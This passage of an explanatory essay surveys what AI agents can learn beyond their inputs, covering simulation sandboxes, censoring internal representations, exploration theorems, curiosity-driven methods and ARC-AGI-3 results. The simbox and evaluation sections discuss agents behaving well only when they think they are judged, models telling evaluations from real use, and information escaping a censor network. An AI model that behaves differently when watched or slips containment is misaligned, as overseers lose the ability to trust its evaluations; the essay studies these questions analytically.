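Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test whether computation alone can create such structure. A cellular automaton is a row of black or white cells that changes step by step, with each cell's next colour depending only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so eight bits are enough to specify a rule. They trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Under rule 15, which produces a periodic pattern, the models soon predicted perfectly. Under rule 30, the models made no progress. Under rule 54, the models kept improving with more compute, and the estimated epiplexity was high.

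All three environments have eight-bit rules, so the length of an environment's description is a poor guide to how much an agent can learn there. The amount of information in the data is also a poor guide. In another comparison, a set of small images contained more total information than the same number of tokens of web text or chess games, but had the least epiplexity because over 99 per cent of that information was unpredictable detail.

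A model can also learn skills that the process that generated its data never used. A mystery writer may choose the murderer first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues. Finzi and colleagues built a simple version of this with sequences of eight symbols. They gave a model some of the probabilities that governed which symbol came next and hid the others. The model learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from the sequence, although the program that generated the sequence never had to estimate anything. A model may therefore learn a method of inference even if its designers withhold all examples of it, because the method helps the model predict.

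Some of this has weaker support than the bound. Finzi and colleagues prove that data with growing epiplexity exist, assuming that certain functions are hard to invert, but they guarantee only logarithmic growth. Their larger figures are estimates from training neural networks. They also caution that epiplexity doesn't measure whether the structure is relevant to a particular task. A designer therefore could not use it to certify that a simulator teaches bridge-building and nothing about explosives.

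### Information that arrives later, and information already inside

If an action can bring in outside information, information about Z can reach H by another route, and the original bound fails. A corrected bound adds the incoming information. If outsiders answer n questions with only "yes" or "no", the agent can gain at most n further bits about Z. A few well-chosen questions can still settle a lot, and a single web page can supply far more information.

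An agent locked in a real laboratory can still learn facts about subjects like physics and chemistry that its designers did not supply. Each swing of a pendulum, for example, carries information about gravity. Designers can keep such information out of a simulation, but not out of a working laboratory.

Even a sealed simulation contains evidence about the people who made it. Designers could remove obvious clues, such as road signs in English, but number systems are easier to overlook. If the simulation's inhabitants count in tens, that is weak evidence that the designers have ten fingers. For E to carry no information about Z, the designers must have been equally likely to build the same environment whether Z was true or false. They can meet this condition for the result of a future coin toss, and probably for the name of a street in Lisbon. It is hard to see how they could meet it for a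 fact about their own senses, interests or purposes, since these guided every choice they made.

### Worlds designed to limit what agents know

*LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (Cannell, 2022) proposes raising powerful agents in simulated worlds whose inhabitants know nothing of modern technology. These worlds, called simboxes (short for simulation sandboxes), would let researchers test whether a design produces agents that care about others. The agents would live their whole lives there while human judges watched and scored them. For risky designs, the score might be the only information allowed out. In the final test, an agent that had won great power would choose either to rule alone or to give up its life to revive all the other agents.

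Cannell would replace technology with magic, so that agents could show their inventiveness by solving puzzles without learning real engineering. The simplest version would be a text adventure run by a language model, and later ones would resemble Minecraft or a detailed fantasy world. He expects the method to require about one extra training run, because developers could do all their experiments in simboxes and train outside them only once, at the end.

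The plan depends on the agent's ignorance for two reasons. An agent that knows nothing about computers should be easier to contain, and one that doesn't know it is being judged has no reason to pretend to be kind. Cannell defends the first point by claiming that a realistic agent's capability is "completely constrained by its training data". He thinks that if Einstein or von Neumann had grown up in a village around 400 BCE, they would at best have become a Pythagoras or a Plato.

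This analogy supports a limit only on what one person can find out in one lifetime with a village's tools. Cannell's own plan includes copies of an agent in a hundred parallel worlds that pool what they learn, so each learns almost a hundred times faster. AlphaZero also went far beyond the rules, which were all that people had given it. If "training data" means the information in the inputs, the claim is true of facts like street names and election results, but false of anything an agent can calculate. The text-adventure version has a further problem because its language model was trained on modern writing. The environment therefore contains much of what the agents are not supposed to know, and they could learn it whenever the model fails to stay in its role.

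The second use of ignorance rests on an assumption that Cannell's own examples undermine. He says that the agents would lack the concepts of computation and simulation, but he also observes that human societies without computers repeatedly came to believe that life is a test followed by judgement. He calls this the larger design challenge, because an agent with that belief might behave well only to earn a reward. He is optimistic because some Greek philosophers and the Confucian tradition put little weight on such ideas. These examples show that a culture can do without them, but not that designers could reliably build one that does.

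A related plan would have developers keep a system unsure whether it is still in training. Critics argue that a capable system would recognise the real world once it was there. The real world is large enough to explain where the system and its operators came from, and it contains far more computing power than the system uses. Its basic laws may also be simpler than the code of a video game, which is full of arbitrary choices. To hide these differences, the developers would have to falsify the system's observations and conclusions without error, even as it became more intelligent. The critics suspect that anyone who understood a mind well enough to do this could build a safe one directly.

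The critics argue for the differences in size and simplicity, but give no argument for their suspicion about what such an understanding would make possible. Most of their points concern a system that has already left the simulation and whose inputs are no longer restricted, so they do not conflict with the information bound. An agent still inside could notice that its world was small and oddly arbitrary, but could learn nothing specific about the outside that the simulation did not reflect. For Cannell, though, even a general suspicion could spoil the test.

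*When can we trust model evaluations?* gives a more general reason to expect such suspicions. Some properties are easier to check than to fake, just as the solution to a hard puzzle can be easier to check than to find. A model should therefore be better at telling an evaluation from real use than an evaluator is at disguising one, at least if the model is very cautious about concluding that a situation is real. The argument shows that suitable checks exist but assumes that the model can find one. That seems reasonable for a model that has read about the real world, but an agent trained entirely in a fantasy world would have no description of reality to compare with its surroundings.

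### How much a few observations can reveal

If some information about the outside always gets into an environment, it matters how much an intelligent agent could learn from it. Yudkowsky (2008) explores this in *That Alien Message*, a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one every second. After almost seven weeks, people have received 4,194,304 bits, which they arrange as a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Ten years later, a second grid arrives and confirms physicists' guess that the first was a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. Many grids later, the senders are still trying to teach the humans the word for "rock", but the humans have already worked out much of the senders' physics and begun to infer their psychology.

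Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what can be learned from data, since each new bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit uncorrelated with some quantity reveals nothing about it. But he argues that people wrongly assume human performance is close to this limit. In the story's best-known passage, he claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple.

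A computational physicist disputes this in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023). Two apples falling side by side do not visibly move toward each other, which seems to count against the idea that masses attract. The attraction between them is billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To explain the fall by gravity, the observer would have to postulate an enormous mass out of view, when a constant downward force would explain the same frames. To measure the attraction between masses in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed a ball of about 160 kg, a specially built balance and a cage to keep out the wind. The physicist concludes that deduction needs observations that isolate the right variables, and that no amount of intelligence can substitute for them.

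The physicist then reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made without any code for gravity, and says that nobody could derive general relativity from them. This slightly overstates the case, because the pictures still carry a trace of real physics. Artists drew the grass to look like real grass, which bends under its own weight. But that trace is far too faint to favour Einstein's theory over Newton's.

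The two sides disagree partly because they make different claims. Yudkowsky says that the superintelligence would *consider* general relativity, perhaps without preferring it, while the physicist asks whether the frames would make it *likely*. One commenter defends Yudkowsky by arguing that both theories predict nearly the same fall, so the choice between them depends on which is simpler. The commenter adds that the equations of general relativity are short, even though they are hard to solve. An agent can invent hypotheses by calculation, which the information bound does not limit, but it needs observations to choose between them, and three frames of an apple supply few useful ones.

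The limit in *That Alien Message* is a theorem, but how close a real machine could come to it is an assumption. Yudkowsky makes a good case that human science falls well below the limit. His standard of comparison, Solomonoff induction, weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and would need infinite computing power. He says he would bet against anyone ever coming close to using sensory data efficiently. The humans in his story also have half a billion years of their own time, and senders who want them to understand. The physicist's limits apply to an observer that can only watch, but an agent that can build a balance and shut out the wind can produce the missing observations itself.

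### Erasing knowledge inside the network

Another proposal would allow forbidden, out-of-domain information in the inputs but remove it from the system's internal representations, the patterns of activity that encode those inputs. During training, a second network (the censor) tries to extract this information from the patterns, and the training procedure adjusts the main network to make the censor fail. To avoid ruining performance, the procedure would erase only information beyond what a simple model known to be safe contains. For instance, a program might learn to play text adventures without learning more about human psychology than an ordinary language model already contains.

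This works only if someone can define what the system should not know. If the designers list forbidden subjects, the system can still learn any subject they forgot, and it may find a solution just outside the list. A list of permitted subjects is safer, because the censor would remove anything the designers forgot to include. One suggested method starts with a censor that removes everything the agent could use to predict its inputs, then prevents the censor from acting on information about the permitted subject. The designers would have to convey that subject through examples, which may imply a narrower or wider subject than they intended.

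Such boundaries are hard to draw, since permitting mechanics also permits the law of the pendulum. A proposed test of the method raises the same issue with languages. A system that learns to translate between languages A and B, and between B and C, can often translate between A and C without any examples. Researchers could apply the censor to translation between A and C and check whether the other two abilities survive. The proposal reported no such experiment, so it provides no evidence that permitted lists work.

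If censoring succeeded, it would show only that this particular censor could not read the information. Finzi and colleagues prove a related result about pseudorandom generators, which are programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string. The string contains no more information than the seed, but it looks almost completely random to any observer with a realistic time limit. In the same way, information could remain in a network in a form that the rest of the network can decode but the censor cannot. Erasure also leaves the outside world unchanged. As one critic of the proposal noted, a capable system in a closed workshop would still benefit from learning about whatever lay just outside, and censoring changes only how strongly training pushes it to do so.

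### When an agent has to try everything

An agent can do damage while it explores. Many theorems about exploration avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) drop this assumption and prove that thorough exploration then destroys or incapacitates the agent.

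Their result concerns *asymptotically optimal* agents. In the strong version, the agent eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up, with probability 1, in every environment that a computer program could describe. In the weak version, this holds only on average over time. Neither version requires the agent to avoid traps, so an agent at the bottom of a pit counts as optimal if nothing it could do would get it out.

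The proof also relies on Cohen and colleagues' No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent close to the maximum reward forever. They then show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent must try everything: for any computable way of behaving, any number of steps, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, the agent will behave that way for that many steps from that situation infinitely often.

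To see why, suppose that an agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, but pulls a lever nine times and then stops for good. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the tenth pull, after which it gives the maximum reward forever. A program could describe this second environment, so the agent must become optimal there too. But the agent sees the same things in both environments, so it also stops after nine pulls in the second one and misses the maximum reward forever. This contradicts the assumption that it is asymptotically optimal. The same argument works for any number of pulls, so the agent can never stop pulling the lever for good.

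If one course of action has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has at most about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 tries and less than a one-in-20,000 chance of surviving 10,000. With infinitely many tries, its chance of survival is zero. The agent can avoid eventual destruction only if it reaches a point where no action open to it offers a lasting chance of destruction. Cohen and colleagues call this state incapacitation, because a person or an autopilot that could do nothing to destroy itself would have lost most of its other abilities too. They prove a slightly weaker version of this result for weakly optimal agents.

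The theorem covers any event, not just destruction, so it also applies to input restriction, where the event could be that the agent reads a document its designers withheld. If a gap in the restrictions means that some course of action keeps offering at least a fixed chance of reaching the document, however small, an asymptotically optimal agent will eventually read it or lose that opportunity for good.

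The theorem gives no timescale, and it doesn't apply to agents that stop exploring when the expected gain is too small. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the second limit with an agent that can take a safe reward of 0.5 at every step or try a second action. The agent initially believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the second action will never give a reward. Otherwise, the action will start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time. Each later reward counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before. Trying the second action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, so it is worth the risk. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes about 99 per cent sure that the action will never give a reward, and another try has an expected value below 0.5. The agent then sensibly stops trying the action, so it is no longer guaranteed to find the best policy in every environment.

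As a remedy, they describe an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn about the environment and the mentor's behavior by letting the mentor act for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise it takes the action it currently believes is best. If rewards in the distant future count for little enough, the probability that Mentee defers to the mentor falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor. The probability falls to zero because Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it cannot keep expecting to learn a substantial amount forever.

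Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor on about 7 per cent of steps. This was a toy problem, and the mentor never made a fatal mistake. Even in theory, the safety guarantee covers only exploration. Mentee could still destroy itself while pursuing a reward if it wrongly generalised from what it had seen.

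Cohen and colleagues also consider having a person veto dangerous actions while the agent otherwise acts freely. They would prefer this if the person could recognise every danger in time. In a complex environment, though, a mentor may avoid a disastrous sequence of actions only because it would never occur to them, and might not recognise the danger if the agent began it.

Mentee's design restricts its actions but not its inputs. It receives every observation that follows from the mentor's choices and its own, and its prior beliefs allow for every computable environment. It may remain ignorant of things that only an experiment the mentor never performs would reveal, but nothing prevents it from inferring them or coming across them while it pursues a reward. Mentee uses the mentor's choices only to learn how the mentor behaves, and it updates its beliefs about the environment only from observations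 and rewards. An agent that also treated those choices as evidence about the environment could learn more from a human mentor, including things that the designers had deliberately left out of the training data.

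## Experiments on exploration in games and simulated worlds

Most experiments on exploration use video games. Researchers can run many copies of a game at once and restart them at any moment. They can also hide the score from the agent and use it afterwards to measure how far the agent got. The R-max agent described earlier explores by assuming that every action it has not tried will bring the largest possible reward. This requires a list of every state, and a game has far too many possible screens to list. Researchers therefore usually have the agent compute an intrinsic reward for encountering something new.

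### How an agent rewards itself for novelty

At each step, the agent receives a reward e from the game, which is often zero, and adds a bonus i of its own:

r = e + i.

The agent then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to collect more total reward. The bonus has to shrink as something becomes familiar, or the agent would have no incentive to explore further.

The simplest bonus counts visits. Each time the agent enters a state s, it adds one to a tally N(s), receives

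i = β/√N(s),

updates its policy and acts again. The constant β sets how much novelty is worth compared with the game's own reward. With β = 1, the bonus is 1.0 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. A hundred visits to one state earn about 18.6 in total, while single visits to a hundred different states earn 100.

Counting visits to each state works badly when the states are images. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* that an agent then visits most states at most once, so nearly every count stays at 1. One remedy is a pseudo-count, in which a statistical model of past screens treats a new screen that resembles them as if the agent had already seen it a few times.

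Another approach is to reward surprise. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained an agent with this loop:

1. The agent observes the screen, takes an action and observes the next screen.
2. A neural network, the encoder, turns each screen into a list of numbers, its features φ.
3. A second network, the forward model, predicts the features of the next screen from the features of the old screen and the action. Call this prediction φ̂.
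4. The agent receives the bonus i = (η/2)‖φ̂ − φ‖², where φ is what the encoder produced for the next screen and η is a scaling constant.
5. Training adjusts the forward model to make the error smaller and the policy to make the reward larger.

Suppose there are two features and η = 1. If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the encoder produces (0.5, 0.5), the bonus is half of 0.3² + 0.4², or 0.125. Once training has cut both errors to a tenth of their original size, the bonus falls to a hundredth of its original value, or 0.00125. The policy keeps steering towards whatever the forward model predicts poorly, and the forward model keeps learning to predict it.

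The encoder is meant to leave out irrelevant details. Pathak and colleagues give the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. If it tried to predict every pixel, it would always fail and so stay curious about the leaves forever. The researchers therefore train the encoder on a different task, in which a third network infers the agent's action from the features of two successive screens. The leaves' movement doesn't help identify the action, so this training doesn't push the encoder to represent it.

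Random network distillation, the method of Burda and colleagues, replaces the future with an easier thing to predict. It uses two networks that both start with random weights. The first, the target, never changes and turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The second, the predictor, learns to produce the same list. At each step the agent reaches a screen, runs both networks on it and receives

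i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²,

where f̂(x) is the predictor's output. It then trains the predictor on the screens it has just visited and updates its policy. The target's numbers mean nothing in themselves, but a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training examples, so a large error marks an unfamiliar screen.

Burda and colleagues checked this with handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, and its error on new images of the other digit fell as they added training examples of that digit. In principle, a predictor could learn to copy the target perfectly on every input, which would reduce the bonus to zero everywhere, but this did not happen in ordinary training. A successor method, *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025), draws the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent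 and easier to analyse. The analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, which may not hold when a neural network estimates them.

The fourth method borrows from active learning. In *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), the agent trains several forward models on the same experience and rewards itself for reaching situations where their predictions differ. The models start from different random weights, so they guess differently about the unfamiliar and come to agree as the data accumulate. With K models, predictions μ₁ to μ_K and average prediction μ̄, the bonus is the variance

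i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ (μ_k − μ̄)².

If five models predict 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the bonus is 0.1. If all five predict the same number, it is zero.

Another advantage of disagreement is that the agent can compute it before acting, whereas prediction error is available only after the agent has seen the outcome, when the outcome is no longer new. *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020) presents Plan2Explore, an agent that trains a world model and five small predictors on the data it has so far. It uses the world model to simulate many possible futures and trains its policy to reach the ones where the predictors disagree. Then it follows that policy in the environment, adds the new data to its store and repeats the cycle.

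Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, such as standing and walking, with only camera images as input. The agent first explored without any reward. They then gave it a reward function, and it used its stored data and world model to learn how to earn the reward, without acting in the simulation again. This is a practical version of the reward-free exploration that Jin and colleagues studied mathematically. Plan2Explore performed nearly as well as an agent that had received rewards throughout, although each comparison used only three runs.

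### The unpredictable screen

Suppose a room contains a television and a button, and each press shows a black picture (0) or a white one (1) at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so an agent that rewards itself for prediction error with η = 1 receives a bonus of 0.125 on every press. Its bonus everywhere else falls towards zero as its forward model improves. Pressing the button eventually gives a larger bonus than anything else, although the agent has nothing left to learn from it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

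| Method | Bonus per press after 10,000 presses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | about 0.014 | Each picture has appeared about 5,000 times |
| Prediction error | 0.125 | The next picture is still a coin toss |
| Random network distillation | near 0 | Each picture has one fixed output to learn |
| Ensemble disagreement | near 0 | Every model settles on 0.5 |

Random network distillation resists this screen because its predictor only has to reproduce the target's output for the current picture, which is fixed for any given picture. The ensemble does have to predict the next picture, but Sekar and colleagues explain that with enough data all the models converge on the average outcome. Their predictions are then wrong on each press, but they agree with one another, so the variance disappears.

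This protection depends on what the screen shows. If it shows random static, the agent never sees the same picture twice, so a bonus based on visit counts stays at its full value. Pathak and colleagues note this weakness of counting. Random network distillation would also keep giving a bonus until the predictor had learned to match the target network's output on static in general.

The most direct remedy is to reward the agent for learning progress, meaning how much its predictions have improved. Predictions of a coin toss never improve, so the agent earns no reward for watching one. Burda and colleagues say that such methods tend to take too much computation to use at scale.

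Pathak and colleagues tested their encoder by replacing 40 per cent of the agent's view with white noise. Their agent still achieved a perfect score, while a version that predicted pixels did badly. But this noise appeared whatever the agent did. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) put a television in a maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, even with Pathak and colleagues' encoder, probably because the agent's own action now changed the picture, so the encoder had to represent the screen to identify the action. In long runs, the agents sometimes still learned to reach the goal every time.

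### Playing without seeing the score

The curiosity experiments of 2017 to 2021 showed that an agent can learn a good deal from novelty alone. Pathak and colleagues placed an agent in a nine-room map from the shooting game *Doom*, where the game's only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the vest was 270 steps away by the best route, an agent without a curiosity bonus never learned to find it, while an agent with the bonus always did. At 350 steps, the agent with the bonus succeeded in 66 per cent of runs, probably two out of three. When Pathak and colleagues replaced the bonus with random numbers, no agent reached the goal, so the benefit came from what the bonus measured and not from the extra randomness.

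In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran curious agents without any game reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the scores only to measure the results. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it would have leaked information about the goal. In some games, an agent rewarded for each moment it stays alive can score well. The agents outscored random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games with the encoder from the 2017 experiments, and in 70 per cent with an encoder that had random, fixed weights.

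In *Super Mario Bros.*, a curiosity-driven agent with 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. In *Breakout*, the agent learned to keep the ball in play because losing restarts the game with the opening wall of bricks, which it could already predict. Two curiosity-driven agents playing *Pong* against each other kept their rallies going so long that the emulator malfunctioned.

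Random play is a low standard, however, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could fall below it. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity often leads to points because game designers put new scenery, enemies and puzzles along the route they want players to take.

*Montezuma's Revenge* became the standard test of exploration because its rewards can be hundreds of steps apart and many mistakes are fatal. The first level has 24 rooms. Burda and colleagues trained agents using random network distillation without the game's reward, and these agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, with one run finding 21. When the researchers added the game's reward, their best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. They claimed that their method was the first to beat average human performance on the game without demonstrations or access to the game's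 internal state. Most of their experiments used 1.97 billion frames, which is more than a year of continuous play at 60 frames per second.

A curious agent can lose track of a promising place. Suppose it explores the start of two corridors, uses up the novelty bonus in the first few rooms of each and gets killed. The unexplored rooms beyond still carry a bonus, but the rooms leading to them no longer do, so the agent may never go back. Even if it tries, its random exploratory actions may kill it on the way.

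Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) designed *Go-Explore* to solve both problems by separating the return from the exploration. The program shrinks each screen to a small, coarse grey picture and treats screens that look the same at this resolution as one place, or cell. It keeps an archive of cells, each with a saved copy of the game at that moment, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has seldom visited.
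2. Load the saved game, which puts the agent back in that cell at once.
3. Take random actions for a while.
4. Save any new cell, and replace the record of an old one if the agent has found a better way to reach it.

The first phase needs no neural network or curiosity bonus. In the second, Ecoffet and colleagues train a network to imitate the best routes under small random disturbances, so that the final agent can play without saved games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, it averaged more than 43,000 points, nearly four times the previous best. With some knowledge of the game supplied by hand, it averaged more than 650,000. In a version published in *Nature* in 2021, they also trained an agent to return to a chosen cell through its own actions, which is much closer to what a robot would have to do.

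### A diamond in Minecraft

In *Minecraft*, a player who wants a diamond has to cut wood, make a crafting table and a wooden pickaxe, mine stone for a stone pickaxe, smelt iron for an iron pickaxe, and then dig deep underground. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues report that their agent DreamerV3 was the first to collect a diamond from scratch, without recordings of human players or a planned sequence of lessons. Like Plan2Explore, DreamerV3 learns a world model from its own experience and improves its policy in imagined futures. Every agent the team trained on the task found a diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at normal speed.

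The agent learned "from scratch" in the sense that it started with no knowledge of the game, but its designers added rewards and made the game easier. In each episode, the agent earned a reward of 1 the first time it reached each of twelve milestones, from the first log through the iron pickaxe to the diamond. It also received small rewards for gaining health and small penalties for losing it. The designers made blocks break much faster than usual because an agent that acts partly at random rarely holds a button down long enough to break one. They also let the agent craft items with a single command.

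DreamerV3 had no novelty bonus either. It explored because its training encouraged some randomness in its choices, and it earned a reward for each milestone it happened to reach. It had to discover how to make an iron pickaxe, but the designers had already set a reward for making one. This was like placing rewards along the chain of 20 positions. Each episode took place in a new world, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

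### Language models in unfamiliar situations

A language model starts with a great deal of knowledge about the world and how people investigate it, but early tests suggested that models used this knowledge poorly when they had to explore. In *Can large language models explore in-context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options that give rewards with different, unknown probabilities. For example, one of five buttons might give a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent.

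A standard algorithm solves such problems by adding a bonus to each button's average payoff. Like the count bonus, it shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the button has been pressed. The language models mostly failed in one of two ways. Some never returned to the best button after a few unlucky results, while others kept pressing all the buttons about equally often. Only one of the configurations tested explored satisfactorily. It combined GPT-4 with a hint to explore, an instruction to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's results that a separate program had computed. That program did part of the model's task, and in a more complicated environment nobody may know what the summary should include.

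A year earlier, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) had reached a more favourable conclusion in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a passive learner can learn how to experiment. They trained it to imitate records of an expert that first set several variables, one at a time, and observed the effects, then used what it had found to raise a target variable. The learner did not choose the experiments, and they left certain causal links out of its training data. When they later let the learner intervene for itself, it experimented, discovered links of the kind it had never seen and used them to reach its goal.

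They then tested a language model trained only to predict the next word. When given a few worked examples of experimentation, with explanations and reasoning, it applied the strategy to new cases. This result is consistent with the theorem that observation alone can leave the direction of cause undecided, because the learner acquired a method from passive data but still had to act to identify any particular cause. Similarly, an agent confined with a pendulum could get the idea of varying the pendulum's length from records of other experiments.

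The two studies also tested different abilities. Lampinen and colleagues' language model had examples of the right strategy in its prompt, whereas the models that played the bandit problems usually had to devise one and keep track of noisy results over many rounds. A model can apply the rule of trying everything once and still be bad at telling when a run of failures is only bad luck.

Training can also strengthen exploration directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards a model for success in a single attempt, so the model gets no reward for an attempt that fails but reveals how the task works. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Yulun Jiang and colleagues (2025) instead reward the model across several successive attempts at the same task. For example, a blind guess might succeed 30 per cent of the time, while an agent that spends its first attempt investigating always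 succeeds afterwards. Guessing is better over a single attempt, but over three attempts it yields 0.9 successes on average, compared with 2 for investigating.

Between attempts, the model writes a reflection on what happened and reads it before trying again, so it can still adapt after training without changing its weights. This method improved performance over ordinary reinforcement learning by 11 per cent on the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, 14 per cent on *Minesweeper* and 19 per cent on a simulated shopping site. The model also did better on harder and unfamiliar tasks. People chose the training tasks in all the experiments in this section, although other researchers have models set their own.

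### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The best-known current test of exploration is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Earlier tests in the series gave a system a few examples of a pattern and asked it to complete another. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes those tests as measures of passive intelligence and the new one as interactive. An agent enters a simple turn-based game without instructions and has to try actions to find out what they do and what the goal is.

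As The Decoder reported in *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people without any preparation solved all 135 environments. The score measures how efficiently an agent gets through each level:

score = (human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.

The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. If that person needed 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores 25 per cent and one that needs 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels have more weight. Only actions in the game count, so thinking between moves doesn't lower the score. The formula therefore rewards experiments that reveal a lot and penalises trying everything. Dasgupta's splitting index measures this same difference between good and bad questions.

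At the release, every leading model scored below 1 per cent. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 0.37 per cent.

ARC Prize then studied 160 attempts by two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The Decoder's account, *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, reports that the models observed accurately but could not combine their observations into a working world model. In a game code-named cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. But it never worked out that to copy the target picture, it had to line up the container before pouring. Knowledge from training also made exploration worse when the models mistook new games for ones they had read about. GPT-5.5 took a puzzle about key combinations for *Breakout* and wasted its moves on a ball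 and paddle that did not exist.

Scores then rose quickly. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists 0.43 per cent for GPT-5.5, 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On 24 July, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a score of 30.16 per cent for that model. On 3 September, ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in one set-up and 99.9 in another.

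The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that passes the game's output to the model and the model's actions back to the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter harness, the system also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and, when the conversation gets too long, compresses the older part instead of cutting it off.

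This difference matters a great deal to an agent that learns by experiment. Suppose it presses a button, sees a wall move and works out that the button controls every wall of that colour. If it records only that the wall moved, it may have to work out the rule again or press the button again, and each extra press lowers its score. The agent on the 20-step chain likewise needed to remember which action had failed.

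The effect had already appeared with GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI shows the model solving all six levels of the game cd82 with two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compression. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports overall scores of 38.3 per cent with these settings and 7.8 per cent without. This is nearly a fivefold gain, while OpenAI's title gives a threefold one, so the two comparisons may not cover the same games.

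Constantin (2026) argues in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's higher score should be credited to the harness, the software around the model. But François Chollet, who created the tests, told both critics and supporters of OpenAI that a harness is unacceptable if it was built for the benchmark or contains knowledge of it, while general settings available to every customer are fair if the tester reports them and their cost.

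Evidence supports Chollet's distinction. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested with a harness that people had built by hand for one game after exploring it themselves. It scored 97.1 per cent on that game and zero on an unfamiliar one. Retained reasoning, by contrast, contains nothing about a game until the model has played it. The Standard score is better for comparing models from different companies, but the Provider Adapter score better indicates what a deployed agent could find out, because such an agent will usually have a memory.

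Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. According to ARC Prize, it wrote the rules of each game as logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. More reasoning also made the test cheaper. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 38.6 per cent for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7 per cent for about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it replaced some experimentation with reasoning and finished the games in fewer moves.

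Later results, if correct, have narrowed the remaining gap. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on the small technology site Paktechstan, reports results that ARC Prize released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with a provider adapter and 70.3 per cent on the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 per cent without one. The article also describes a prize-winning method by Alexis Fox and colleagues that lets a model use code to search a full record of what it has seen and done.

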